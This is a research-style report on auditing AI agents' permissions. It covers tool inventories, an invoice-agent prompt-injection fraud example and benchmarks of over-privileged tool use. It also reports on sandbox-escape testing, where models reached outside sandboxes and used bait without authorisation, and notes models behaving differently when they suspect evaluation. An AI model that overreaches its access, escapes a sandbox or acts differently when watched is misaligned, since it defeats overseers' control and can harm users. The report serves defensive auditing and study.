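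The coverage results need the most caution because Dutta and Moharir designed both the format and the test. They used 52 risk scenarios in 14 categories to check whether a record has the fields a reviewer would need to notice each risk. AgentRiskBOM exposed 100% of the applicable categories, against 10.5% for an ordinary software bill of materials and 20.9% for one designed for AI models. It also covered 14 of 16 capability dimensions, while the three older formats covered between 1 and 2. On 13 of the 16 dimensions, including approval steps and tool permissions, AgentRiskBOM gets full marks and all three older formats get zero, which is unsurprising because those formats are meant to list software packages or describe a model's training. The comparison shows that a company can't reuse its existing paperwork for this purpose, but it doesn't show that AgentRiskBOM would cover every risk that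 matters, since somebody else's list might include risks it has no field for.

Coding agents averaged 34.6 out of 100 on a measure of whether investigators could reconstruct an incident, and agents that answer from retrieved documents averaged 21.0. An auditor should therefore expect to find much of the log column empty.

Other formats are in development. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) sketches an "Agent Bill of Materials" but says it is not yet a ratified standard. For now, two companies' inventories may not be comparable.

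### Listing capabilities instead of tools

A tool-by-tool record grows with every tool added, and new tools appear all the time. Khoo, Foo and Lee (2025), in *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*, propose listing capabilities instead. Their Agentic Risk and Capability Framework comes from Singapore's government technology agency and a Singapore university, and is different from the TrustX scheme with the same initials. They use "capability" to mean an action the agent can carry out alone with its tools and resources, which is closer to an action type than to a model's raw ability. They observe that several search products enable the same action, while GitHub's MCP server alone enables many. Rules for each product would be too detailed and soon out of date.

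The framework has 13 capabilities. Three are cognitive, such as delegating to other agents. Seven involve interaction, such as business transactions and official communication. The other three are running code, managing files and data, and managing systems. A developer ticks the capabilities an agent has and looks up the associated risks in a shared register. The team then rates each risk from 1 to 5 for impact and for likelihood, and applies controls to the risks that reach the company's thresholds.

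Khoo and colleagues assess two hypothetical agents. A research agent with three capabilities starts with 38 risks, of which 10 remain after the ratings and lead to 17 controls. An agent that builds web apps for people who can't program has seven capabilities and starts with 48 risks, of which 25 remain. The gap between 10 and 25 arises partly because the research agent's owner chose to ignore risks with a likelihood below 4, while the web app agent's owner ignores only those below 3.

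This solves the problem of length, and a manager can understand "business transactions" more easily than a list of software functions. But the categories are less detailed. "File and data management", for example, covers both reading a supplier's address and deleting the supplier database. The framework also treats risks from combinations of capabilities as residual risks, to consider after applying the controls, although data theft through an agent typically depends on such a combination. A company with hundreds of agents could reasonably sort them by capability and keep tool-level inventories for the ones it examines closely.

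### An invoice agent

Suppose a company's agent processes suppliers' invoices. It can read a mailbox, search the web, look up and edit supplier records, send email and submit payments. The auditor reads the code, checks each login with the system that issued it, and fills in this inventory.

| Tool | Action type | Credentials | Reversible? | Approval step | Log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read mailbox | Read | Accounts mailbox login, which can also send and delete | Changes nothing | None | Mail server |
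| Search the web | Read, but sends search terms out | Key for a search service | No, the terms have left the company | None | Agent's own log |
| Look up supplier | Read | Database login with full read and write access | Changes nothing | None | Database |
| Edit supplier record | Write | Same database login | Yes, the database keeps old values | None | Database, with old and new values |
| Send email | Send | Same mailbox login | No | A person approves mail to new addresses | Mail server |
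| Submit payment | Pay | Bank key with a limit of €5,000 per payment | Rarely | A person approves payments above €500 | Bank and agent's own log |

This agent belongs under "constrained write" in an untrusted environment on NIST's grid, because anyone can email it. Its actions get the middle rating on Cihon and colleagues' scale, because every tool has a preset purpose.

The credentials and action type columns don't match for the supplier lookup tool. Looking up a supplier is a read action, but the tool's login allows changes to any record, so only the tool's code keeps it read-only. Giving the tool a separate read-only login would easily fix this.

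The most serious problem involves three rows of the table. A fraudster writes to the mailbox, pretends to be a regular supplier and says that the supplier's bank account has changed. The agent updates the record, which needs no approval. A week later the real supplier sends an invoice for €3,000. The person who checks the payment sees a familiar name and the correct amount and approves it, and the money goes to the fraudster. Every entry in the table was accurate. The edit was reversible, but restoring the old account number won't bring back the money. The auditor should therefore record what the approver sees as well as whether an action needs approval. The company could require approval for any change of bank details, or show the approver that the details changed last week.

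Both amounts in the payment row apply to single payments, so ten payments of €499 would need no approval.

Now the company adds a command line so the agent can write short programs to convert invoices that some suppliers send in odd formats. The command line runs on the same server as the agent's software, which stores the database password and the bank key there. This change adds only one row to the inventory, but it makes several existing entries unreliable.

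| Entry | Why it may no longer hold | What would keep it reliable |
|---|---|---|
| Looking up a supplier only reads | A command can use the database password to write | A read-only login, with the other password out of reach |
| Each tool uses its own credentials | A command can use any key it finds on the server | Keys stored where commands can't read them |
| Edits are reversible | A command might delete the old values too | A login that can't delete history |
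| A person approves mail to new addresses | A command can contact the mail server directly | Approval in the mail system itself |
| A person approves payments above €500 | A command can contact the bank directly | Approval at the bank |
| The agent's own log is complete | A command might alter it, or do many things under one entry | Logs on another system |

The bank's €5,000 limit still applies, and the bank's and mail server's logs remain intact, because other systems enforce or keep them. The entries that no longer hold all depended on the agent's own software or on a login with too much access. Another column stating which system enforces each limit would help, and the auditor could fill it in before anyone proposes giving the agent a command line.

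The new row is nearly useless by itself because its action type is "anything the server allows" and its reversibility depends on the command. If the command line ran in a sandbox with no keys and no network access, the auditor could write something much more specific, such as "reads and writes files in one temporary folder", and the old entries would still be correct. Ranking the rows requires a scoring method.

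### Credentials that belong to someone else

The accuracy of an inventory depends on how much the auditor knows about each login, and agents often use logins that are shared or belong to people. In Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026), a survey of 228 IT and security professionals, 43% said their organisations' agents used shared service accounts and 31% said agents operated under people's identities. Aembit, which sells access management for agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions, so the figures are only a rough guide.

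If an agent runs under an employee's identity, its permissions differ from one employee to the next and change when somebody gets promoted, so no single entry in the credentials column would be correct. When an account is shared, auditors can't tell which agent or person acted from a log that shows only the account. Microsoft recommends that each agent have its own identity and a named owner, and that logs record the role the agent used, the user it acted for, the resource it accessed, and an identifier that links the agent's request to its effect in the other system.

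### Descriptions that don't match the code

A tool's own description is an unreliable source for the action-type column because nothing forces it to be true. MCP lets a server label a tool as read-only or destructive, and Model Context Protocol (2026), the project's blog, suggests that an agent's software could approve read-only tools automatically and ask a person about destructive ones. But the project's June 2025 specification, Model Context Protocol (2025), says that software connecting to a server must treat such labels as untrusted by default.

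Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, measured how often tool descriptions are wrong. They extracted 19,200 tools from 2,214 servers and used a language model to compare each description with the code. The model flagged 1,907 tools (9.93%) as inconsistent, and 35% of the servers had at least one such tool. Another 11.3% of the tools had no description.

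The true share of inconsistent tools is probably a little higher. Shi and colleagues checked 200 tools that the program had passed and found 5 inconsistent, while 8 of 200 that it had flagged were consistent. If those rates hold for the whole set, about 2,200 tools are inconsistent, which is 13% of the tools with a description rather than the measured 11.2%.

Most of the mismatches are less alarming than the total suggests. In the most common kind, at 35%, the description includes features that the code lacks, which often just means that a task fails. This can be dangerous when the missing feature is a safeguard. According to one tool's description, a person had to approve each order to an exchange, but the code submitted orders immediately. About a quarter of the mismatches were undeclared side effects. For example, a tool described as converting PDF files locally uploaded them to an outside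 service. An inventory copied from these descriptions would list the wrong approval requirement for the first tool and the wrong action type for the second.

Auditors can solve this by reading the code when they have it. But many MCP servers run on somebody else's computers, where auditors can't inspect the code even with Santra and colleagues' method. The inventory should note that its entries for tools on those servers rely on the supplier's unverified description.

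### Tools that change after the inspection

Bolin observes that an MCP server can change its tools during a run. The draft Model Context Protocol specification also lets the tool list vary with the caller's credentials, so an auditor who requests the list with a test account may get a shorter one than the agent does.

Over longer periods, inspection can miss changes. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026) followed a public registry of MCP servers for 89 days. Only 8.6% of the 19,099 servers rewrote their descriptions in that time, according to a summary in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026). That figure doesn't show how often the tools themselves changed. The registry keeps no versions of tool definitions, according to *Same Name, Different Server* (2026), so a server can change what its tools do without leaving a trace there. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) lists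 replacing an existing tool with a new implementation as one way servers evolve, and someone reading the registry would miss that kind of change.

A company can store a digital fingerprint of the code for each tool that runs on its own machines, and check the code against that fingerprint before each run. If a tool runs on a remote server, the company can fingerprint only the tool's description, so it would not notice a change to the code.

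### Access that widens gradually

Companies also change their agents' permissions, often without anyone deciding to give an agent broad access. Microsoft describes a team that gives an agent a "Reader" role because its first job is to find problems. When the team later wants the agent to fix those problems too, it grants write access, but more than the new job requires. Each step seems reasonable, and nobody reviews the agent's combined permissions. An inventory from the first month would miss the access added later.

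*CreepScope* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to measure access that outlasts its purpose. The method counts the permissions that an agent holds at each step of a job but doesn't need at that moment. For example, a job might have three steps, in which the agent reads a file, changes a setting and sends a message, and each step needs one permission.

| How the agent gets its permissions | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Total |
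|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three at the start | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Each when first needed, with none removed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Each when needed, then removed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Granting permissions only when the agent needs them halves the total, from 6 to 3. But leftover permissions account for 3 in both of the first two rows, and only removing them lowers that number. Yu and colleagues found the same pattern in 12 simulated workflows, where the average totals were 26, 13 and 0. The zero comes from a system that always knew what each step required, which a real company won't know. An auditor can still use the method to look for permissions whose last legitimate use has passed.

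Research seems to neglect the removal of permissions. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents with lasting memory, found many mechanisms for granting and checking permissions but almost none for revoking them or letting them expire. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a study of failures between people and agents, counts 44 cases in which access or authority granted for one purpose spread to others. In 16 of them, less autonomous agents disclosed material that the original grant no longer covered or had never covered. In the other 28, more autonomous agents carried old access into new tasks.

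An auditor can find some permissions an agent no longer needs by recording when and why the company granted each one, and comparing that reason with the agent's current job. An invoice agent, for example, may have received write access to supplier records for a one-off clean-up two years ago. If nobody can name a current use for that access, the company can remove it without first finding out whether the agent would misuse it.

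## Controlled tests of how agents use their access

An auditor has to run an agent to find out how it uses the access it keeps. In a controlled test, the auditor gives the agent a task in a prepared environment, records every tool call and checks the calls against a rule. The auditor can then change one thing, such as the model or the list of tools, and run the test again. The result is usually a percentage, which is easy to misread if the reader doesn't know what it is a percentage of.

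### Three measures

*SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, defines several measures auditors can calculate. The unsafe action rate is the share of test scenarios in which the agent takes at least one action that breaks the policy. The policy adherence rate is the share of all the agent's actions that comply with the policy.

The unsafe action rate and the policy adherence rate can give very different impressions of the same test. Suppose an agent works through 200 scenarios and takes 10 actions in each, for a total of 2,000. Six actions break the policy, each in a different scenario. The unsafe action rate, measured per scenario, is 6/200, or 3%. The policy adherence rate, measured per action, is 1,994/2,000, or 99.7%. A company selling the agent would presumably prefer to quote the second figure. If all six violations had happened in one scenario, the unsafe action rate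 would be 0.5% and adherence would still be 99.7%.

Adherence also doesn't show how the risk of a violation grows with the length of a job. If each action independently has a 0.3% chance of breaking the policy, a run of 10 actions has about a 3% chance of containing a violation, and a run of 100 actions has a 26% chance. So an unsafe action rate from short test scenarios will probably be too low for an agent that works for hours.

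Both measures depend on labelling actions correctly. Calls that are acceptable individually can cause harm together, so an auditor who labels each call separately can miss it. Dehghantanha advises using hard evidence where possible, such as changed files and network records, having people check 10–20% of the automatic labels, and never letting the system under test grade itself.

Unlike the other measures, privilege-escalation distance comes from a diagram of the system. The diagram has an arrow wherever one part can influence another, and the distance is the smallest number of arrows between an untrusted input and a privileged action. For the invoice agent, a stranger's email influences the model and the model submits a payment, so the distance is 2. If a person at the bank had to approve the payment, the distance would be 3. A longer distance means more barriers, but the measure ignores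 how strong each one is. An approver who always clicks yes adds as much distance as one who phones the supplier to check. The measure is therefore useful for finding very short paths but poor for comparing two systems with similar scores.

### How many runs are enough

Suppose the agent gets through 200 independent runs without a single failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of that happening is (1 − p)^200. Setting this equal to 5% and solving gives

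p = 1 − 0.05^(1/200) ≈ 0.015

An agent that fails 1.5% of the time would still complete 200 test runs without a failure about one time in twenty. If it handled 10,000 invoices a month, it would get about 150 of them wrong. When a test finds no failures, the 95% upper limit on the agent's failure rate is approximately 3 divided by the number of runs.

| Independent runs with no failures | Failure rate the test can't rule out |
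|---|---|
| 200 | 1.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

Failure rates estimated from a small number of failures are also imprecise. Six failures in 200 runs are compatible with a true rate of roughly 1% to 6%. If a new version of the agent fails three times instead of six, the difference may be due to chance.

The calculation assumes independent runs, and auditors can easily break this assumption. Running 20 scenarios ten times each produces 200 runs, but these mostly show how reliably the agent handles those 20 scenarios. Repetition is still worthwhile because an agent may behave differently on each attempt. Dehghantanha recommends several trials per scenario, a clean reset between trials, and confidence intervals.

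An auditor who runs a scenario several times also has to decide what counts as failing it. An agent with a 5% chance of failing each attempt has about a 40% chance of failing at least once in ten attempts. The 40% figure is more relevant if an attacker can keep trying, and the 5% figure to ordinary mistakes on a job the agent does once.

### Choosing a stronger tool than the task needs

Two recent benchmarks measure over-privilege, meaning that an agent uses more access than its task requires. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 544 simulated scenarios in areas such as databases, healthcare and business. In each scenario the agent had six tools that could each do the job, three with lower privileges and three with higher. For example, an agent that needs to check a calendar could use a tool that reads only the calendar or one that can search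 the user's whole workspace, including email and files.

The researchers also made the lower-privilege tools fail temporarily with errors unrelated to permissions, such as a lost connection. The agent had up to five turns, so it could retry, switch to another lower-privilege tool or use a stronger one. The researchers counted it as over-privileged if it used a stronger tool before trying every lower-privilege tool.

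Six of the 11 models did this in more than 30% of scenarios. The rates were highest for two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B at 64.9% and LLaMA-3.1-8B at 55.9%. GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 stayed below 10%. The breakdown for Claude Sonnet 4.6 adds up to 14 of 544 scenarios, or 2.6%.

Many of the over-privileged choices followed temporary tool failures. GPT-5.2 went straight to a higher-privilege tool in only 5 scenarios. It did so in another 13 after one lower-privilege tool had failed, and in 35 more after two had failed. A test in which every tool works would have missed about 90% of its over-privileged choices. This seems like the most useful finding for auditors, since connections drop in real systems and breaking a tool on purpose is an easy test to run.

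Many of the stronger tools in the test gave administrator access or skipped a safety check, and a dropped connection doesn't seem to justify either. Switching after two failures may be reasonable in other cases, since a person who gets connection errors from two tools might well conclude that the third won't work either. The models' choices also varied by type of risk. They were most willing to use administrator access or bypass a check, and least willing to extend an action to more people or systems than the user had asked for.

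Ordinary safety training didn't fix over-privileged tool use. Yang and colleagues trained two small models to refuse harmful requests. On a separate test of harmful behaviour, one model's score fell from 67.4% to 10.5% and the other's from 41.9% to 6.7%. But over-privileged tool use fell only from 68.8% to 62.5% in the first model, and it rose from 50.4% to 60.7% in the second. That makes sense, because a task like checking a calendar isn't harmful and gives the model nothing to refuse. Telling models to prefer weaker tools helped, but less so once tools began to fail. Training them specifically on this kind of choice helped more, and lowered Qwen3-8B's rate of over-privileged tool use to 27%.

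### Skills and their limits

*FORTIS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studied skills, which are reusable written instructions that tell an agent how to do a kind of task, which tools to use and where to stop. It tested ten models on email, online shopping and file management. In one part, the model read a request and picked one of 20 skills. It failed if it picked a skill with more privileges than necessary or gave no usable answer. Across 600 requests, the failure rate ranged from 35.5% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 52.7% for GPT-5.4.

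In the other part, the model received the right skill, its full text and a list of more than 50 tools, and chose which tools to use. Across 1,543 requests, failure rates ranged from 45.2% for Qwen 3.6-Max to 66.6% for GPT-5.4. These rates include both answers with tools outside the correct set and cases where the model gave no usable answer, but not answers with too few tools. The table lists each of these outcomes separately for six of the models, with "too few tools" calculated as the remainder.

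| Model | Exactly right | Tools outside the correct set | Too few tools | No usable answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 15.2% | 43.8% | 18.2% | 22.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.4% | 47.9% | 17.1% | 14.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.4% | 56.0% | 20.8% | 0.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 26.1% | 47.2% | 26.5% | 0.2% |
| Qwen 3.6-Max | 25.9% | 45.0% | 28.9% | 0.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 16.9% | 61.2% | 21.9% | 0.0% |

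GPT-5.4 has the highest failure rate of the ten models but the lowest rate of over-privilege. Li and colleagues exclude answers with too few tools from their failure rate, and their claim that models almost never fail by being too cautious is true only for that reason. Such answers made up more than a quarter of all answers from Claude Opus 4.7.

This part also uses a strict definition of over-privilege. Any tool outside the correct set counts, so a model that adds a harmless read-only tool gets the same mark as one that adds a tool for deleting mailboxes. The 44–61% range is therefore better read as the share of answers with at least one unnecessary tool.

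Failure rates depended heavily on how the request was worded. When a request made the necessary level of access fairly explicit, models failed to pick the right skill 3–17% of the time. When it suggested a broader scope than the user needed, they failed 75–87% of the time. In the tool-choice part, GPT-5.4 failed on 92% of requests where a broader tool was more convenient and on 96% of those close to the skill's stated limits. The researchers used the sort of vague requests that people make every day and didn't try to trick the models.

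Claude Sonnet 4.6 had an over-privilege rate of 2.6% in one benchmark and 56% in the tool-choice part of the other. Since the model is the same, the gap must come from the tests. Yang and colleagues removed scenarios whose wording made the stronger tools look better. Li and colleagues deliberately made the stronger tools more convenient by requiring fewer details from the user, and they never told the models to prefer lower privileges. An auditor shouldn't quote either number as the model's general over-privilege rate. It is safer to compare models within one benchmark, or the same agent before and after a change.

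Li and colleagues conclude that a limit written in a skill works as advice, and that the software around the model should enforce it. Their results support this fairly well, even though the scoring was strict.

### Showing the agent fewer tools

One way to enforce a limit is to hide tools until the agent needs them. Iyer and Suresh Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, tested several ways to do this with 100 simulated tools and 182 tasks. Some tasks included a prompt injection, a planted instruction to use a high-risk tool. The agent in the main experiment was a simple script that followed the planted instruction whenever the tool was available. This is a sensible worst case because it tests the tool hiding without relying on a model's good judgement.

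Their own filter shows a risky tool only if the tool is on a path to the user's goal and the system has confirmed that the action is authorised. For example, the email tool stays hidden until the system confirms the recipient.

| Tools the agent can see | Risky tools visible per step | Planted instructions that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 26.00 | 100% | 100% |
| Ten best matches for the request | 2.66 | 100% | 100% |
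| Those able to run at that moment | 1.51 | 75% | 100% |
| Those needed for the next step | 0.20 | 25% | 100% |
| Needed and authorised, badly tuned | 0.15 | 0% | 89% |
| Needed and authorised, well tuned | 0.18 | 0% | 100% |

Selecting tools by how well they matched the request hid about 90% of the risky ones but stopped none of the attacks. The tools the attacker wanted were relevant to the request, so they stayed visible. Arguments based on the number of tools have the same weakness, because a shorter list helps only if it leaves out the tools the attacker needs.

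The fifth row shows what happens when the filter withholds tools that the agent needs. One setting controls how strongly the filter avoids risky tools when it plans a route to the goal. When the setting was too low, the filter planned a short route through a risky tool, then withheld that tool because nobody had authorised it, and the agent got stuck. About 20 of the 182 tasks failed this way, including half of those that required an authorised action. With a higher setting, the filter planned a longer route with a confirmation step, and the failures disappeared. An auditor who sees a perfect safety score should also ask for the completion rate, because a company whose agents keep getting stuck is likely to turn the filter off.

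Iyer and Suresh Babu repeated part of the experiment with seven commercial and open models. For every model, planted instructions worked 25% of the time when the filter showed tools needed for the next step, and never when it also required authorisation. The models made the harmful call every time the tool was visible, perhaps partly because the test forced most of them to select a tool at each step. The result is better evidence about the filter than about how easily these models fall for an attack.

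The zero is close to a logical certainty, since an agent can't call a tool that the software blocks. But it depends on attackers being unable to fake the authorisation, and Iyer and Suresh Babu show that the defence collapses when they can. It also depends on correct descriptions of each tool's risks and requirements. Iyer and Suresh Babu described 100 tools by hand, and this would be harder if tools changed after inspection. The filter also can't stop an agent from misusing a tool it has legitimate access to.

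### Reaching outside a weakened sandbox

The experiments described so far gave agents a fixed set of tools. An agent with a command line can also look for access that nobody offered it. O'Rahilly and Kaviani (2026), in *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, describe how Anthropic tests for this. The testers put a model in a sandbox with a deliberate weakness, gave it a routine task, and placed something outside the sandbox that would help it finish.

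*Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统*, a Chinese-language news report by 杨 (2026), describes the Siren test in more detail. It has 26 flawed sandboxes and more than 1,700 scenarios, and the bait may be a file, a password or a simulated internet service. The task description can create urgency or ask the model to search for something, but it never tells the model to leave the sandbox or permits it to use what is outside. A second, properly secured sandbox surrounds the flawed one. This precaution matters because models can affect the real world during tests. In a separate UK AI Security Institute test with internet access, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

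Anthropic separates three things a model might do, and the percentages differ a lot depending on which one is being counted.

- Reaching outside, or trying to. Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 models did this in 21–32% of scenarios.
- Using what it found there, with or without reasonable authorisation.
- Using it without reasonable authorisation, which Anthropic calls misaligned use. The figure was 25.8% for Mythos 5, 12.7% for Mythos 5.1, and 0.6–1.6% for Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 models.

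The newest models have improved a lot, but mostly in what they do after finding a way out of the sandbox. They still test the boundary in a fifth to a third of cases. If the sandbox protects something sensitive, an agent that looks around outside and then stops may already have read a file it shouldn't have.

Attempts to reach outside the sandbox fell by 68–96% when the prompt described the sandbox, set out the limits and told the model to stop and report if it lacked permission. Written rules seem to have worked better here than they did for Li and colleagues, possibly because "stop and report" gives the model something specific to do when it gets stuck, while a skill's description of its scope leaves more to interpretation. This is only a guess, since the models were also different.

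Anthropic also tested a tool for reporting weaknesses in the sandbox and an automatic check on each action before it runs. With all three measures in place, misaligned use fell to 0% in five models and 0.1% in Mythos 5. By the earlier approximation, zero failures in 1,700 independent scenarios would still be consistent with a true rate of nearly 0.2%. These scenarios share 26 sandboxes and so aren't fully independent, which probably makes the uncertainty greater. According to 杨, Anthropic warns that the figures don't estimate risk in real use and that the measures don't replace fixing the sandbox.

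### Teams of agents

Companies increasingly split a job among several agents, but a test of one agent may not predict how the team behaves. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine running on the same model. Each team had a project manager and eight coding agents that could not message one another. The researchers used five Claude models and ran each setup about 30 times.

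In one task, the agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to no more than $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and sending a patient home cost $500. The test set had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis. Catching 95% meant treating at least 27 people, so the lowest possible average cost was (27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100, or $1,445 per patient. No program could meet both goals, so the agents had to choose between them.

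The second task, also impossible, was to recommend 50 news articles that would attract many views but contain little misinformation. The table shows how much lower the teams scored on safety than single agents. For sepsis, safety is the share of cases caught, and for news it is the share of recommended articles that were not misinformation.

| Model | Sepsis | News |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 59 points lower | 3 points lower |
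| Opus 4.7 | 36 points lower | 12–17 points lower |
| Opus 4.6 | 35 points lower | 12–17 points lower |
| Opus 4.1 | About 5 points lower | 12–17 points lower |
| Sonnet 4.6 | About 1 point lower | 12–17 points lower |

Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, had the largest gap on one task and the smallest on the other. So an auditor can't assume that a more capable model makes a safer team, or use the results of one team task to predict those of another.

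Srinivasan and colleagues think the main cause is diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem for somebody else. Each coder worked on one part of the program. Agents in teams were less likely to test the whole program, to notice that it missed sick patients, and to fix the problem when they did notice. In the sepsis task, the average gap across models was 24 percentage points. It shrank to 4 points after the researchers adjusted for whether anyone in a run had tested the program, found harm and tried to fix it.

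This evidence is decent but has weaknesses. Another Claude model judged whether each agent had tested, noticed or fixed anything. It had to support each finding with a quotation, but it knew how the run had turned out, which could have biased its judgement. The adjustment is also a statistical comparison between runs, so something else could have caused both the lack of testing and the poor result. For the news task, the explanation held up consistently with only one model.

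The attempted remedies are probably more useful to an auditor. Having agents review each other's work didn't reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. A group chat helped some models in the sepsis task but was unreliable overall. The most effective remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements and make one coder responsible for the safety of the whole program, with the authority to change any part of it. On ten consulting tasks, a similar combination gave the best ethical scores with Opus 4.1, which had the clearest gap on those tasks.

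An agent inventory should therefore record which agent, if any, is responsible for the combined result. The safety lead works by giving one agent wider authority, so a rule that every agent must have the narrowest possible job could make this problem worse.

### How long a task an agent can finish

Some tests measure how much an agent can accomplish alone. The best-known measure is the time horizon, which METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). Skilled people do a set of tasks, and their times define how long each task is. The model then attempts the same tasks, and the researchers fit a curve of its success rate against task length. The time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%. If a model completes 90% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 20% of sixteen-hour tasks, its time horizon is four hours. A skilled person would need four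 hours for a task of that length, but the model may take much less.

The method needs tasks that the model usually fails. If a newer model completes 80% of the sixteen-hour tasks and the set has nothing longer, the curve never falls to 50% within the data. The estimate then depends on the assumed shape of the curve and on a handful of the hardest tasks, and the only supported conclusion is "more than sixteen hours". Leading models now often finish software tasks that take a skilled person a day or more, so task sets that stop at around that length can no longer separate them well. Adding longer tasks is expensive because it means paying skilled people to spend days on each one.

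For an audit, the time horizon gives some indication of how far an agent could get with a plan, harmful or not, but it doesn't measure whether the agent stays within its intended scope. Models with longer horizons also tend to receive longer jobs, which give them many more chances to break a rule. A 50% success rate is also too low a threshold for this purpose, since few companies would let an agent make payments if half of them went wrong.

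### Whether test behaviour carries over to real use

Most of these tests are much simpler than real work. Yang and colleagues simulated their tools and stopped after five turns. The models in Li and colleagues' benchmark named the tools they would use but never used them. An agent that has spent three hours on a job, with a long record of errors and half-finished work in its prompt, might behave quite differently. These results offer little evidence about whether it would be more or less careful.

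Test designers also search for situations in which models fail. Anthropic warns on its Alignment Science Blog that failure rates from such searches are only rough, because researchers often tailor the details to the models they are testing at the time. A newer model may score better only because nobody has yet found the version of the scenario that would make it fail. This applies to both Siren's bait and vague requests for email tools.

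A harder problem is that models increasingly suspect they are being tested. Anthropic uses a model's internal workings to judge whether the model treated the situation as a test and let that affect a significant choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that this happened in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. The post mainly complains that Anthropic says very little about how this changes the model's behaviour, or even in which direction. A model might behave better because it thinks someone is watching, or worse because it assumes the situation isn't real.

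Suspicion of being tested could therefore explain some of the improvement in the sandbox results, but probably not all of it. Opus 5.5 scored 36% on the same awareness measure, almost the same as Mythos 5.1. Yet the rate of misaligned use in the sandbox test was 12.7% for Mythos 5.1 and at most 1.6% for the Claude 5.5 models. If awareness were the main reason for good behaviour, these rates should be much closer. The comparison is imperfect because the awareness scores come from a different set of tests. A more direct check would compare the agent's behaviour in two versions of the same scenario, one with obvious signs of a test and one built from the records of a real job.

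## Measurements of agents in everyday use

Most of the work in records of everyday use is real, so an agent doing it has less reason to suspect a test. But these records weren't designed for auditing. One large study counts the tools that developers publish and download for agents, while another counts individual tool calls. Their results look contradictory only because their percentages have different denominators.

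### What 177,436 public tools allow agents to do

For *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) collected 177,436 public tools created between November 2024, when the MCP standard came out, and February 2026. Most came from GitHub, where Stein searched for projects that mentioned "mcp server" and had at least one star. The rest came from the Smithery registry. Stein used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to remove entries that were only documentation or unrelated code. After this and other filtering, 19,388 of 73,338 candidate MCP servers remained.

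Claude then classified each tool from its name, its description and a summary of the server's documentation. Claude had no data on how the tools ran, so a misleading description would produce a wrong label. People with master's or doctoral degrees in machine learning labelled samples of the same material without seeing Claude's answers. Their labels matched Claude's 81% of the time on whether a tool reads, reasons or acts (NIST's three functional categories), but only 72% on whether it is general-purpose. Fleiss' kappa was 0.7 for the first question and 0.3 for the second, so the figures for general-purpose tools are rough.

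Stein names five attributes of tools that widen agents' action space.

| Attribute | What widens the action space | Measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Direct impact | Acting instead of only reading or reasoning | Action tools rose from 27% to 65% of downloads, November 2024 to February 2026 |
| Generality | Open environments, such as the web, instead of one fixed system | General-purpose tools rose from 41% to 50% of downloads over the same period |
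| Task domain | High-stakes work instead of low-stakes work | 67% of tools published by February 2026 were for software and IT |
| Geography | Use across many countries instead of one | About half of downloads in 2025 came from the United States |
| AI co-authorship | Tools written with AI help instead of by people alone | New servers with signs of AI help rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026 |

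An auditor examining one agent can use direct impact, generality and task domain straight away. Geography and co-authorship are more informative about agents as a whole. Stein includes co-authorship because agents that write tools for other agents could widen the action space faster than people can review it.

### Judging stakes from occupations

Stein used O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, to estimate the stakes of 177,436 tools, which were too many to judge by hand. Claude matched each tool to one of 18,796 work tasks by choosing a broad field, then a group of tasks within it, then a single task. Each task belongs to one or more occupations, and each occupation has an O\*NET score from 0 to 100 based on workers' ratings of how much their decisions affect other people and their employer's reputation or money. Stein counted a score below 50 as low stakes and one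 above 75 as high.

Most action tools supported medium-stakes occupations, such as computer systems administration. Finance was the exception, with more action tools in high-stakes occupations than the overall pattern predicted. This exception doesn't mean much, because an occupation's stakes explained only about 3% of the variation in how many tools it had.

The score also describes the occupation rather than the tool, so it can overstate or understate a tool's risk. Stein found that tools for high-stakes occupations usually help with lesser tasks, such as processing medical images, rather than authorising prescriptions. Conversely, a tool that deletes a company's main database would count as medium stakes because it falls under systems administration. The method is good enough for sorting a huge population of tools, but a company that knows its own agents would do better to assess directly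 what each tool could damage.

### Downloads as a stand-in for use

The rise from 27% to 65% is based on downloads because outsiders can't see how often agents call these tools. Stein found download counts in the two main software package registries for 3,854 servers, about a fifth of the total. A download means that a person or an automated system installed the server. The counts leave out servers that run remotely and ready-made connectors that people switch on inside a chatbot. Stein warns that the counts may mostly show what developers are trying out rather than what companies run every day.

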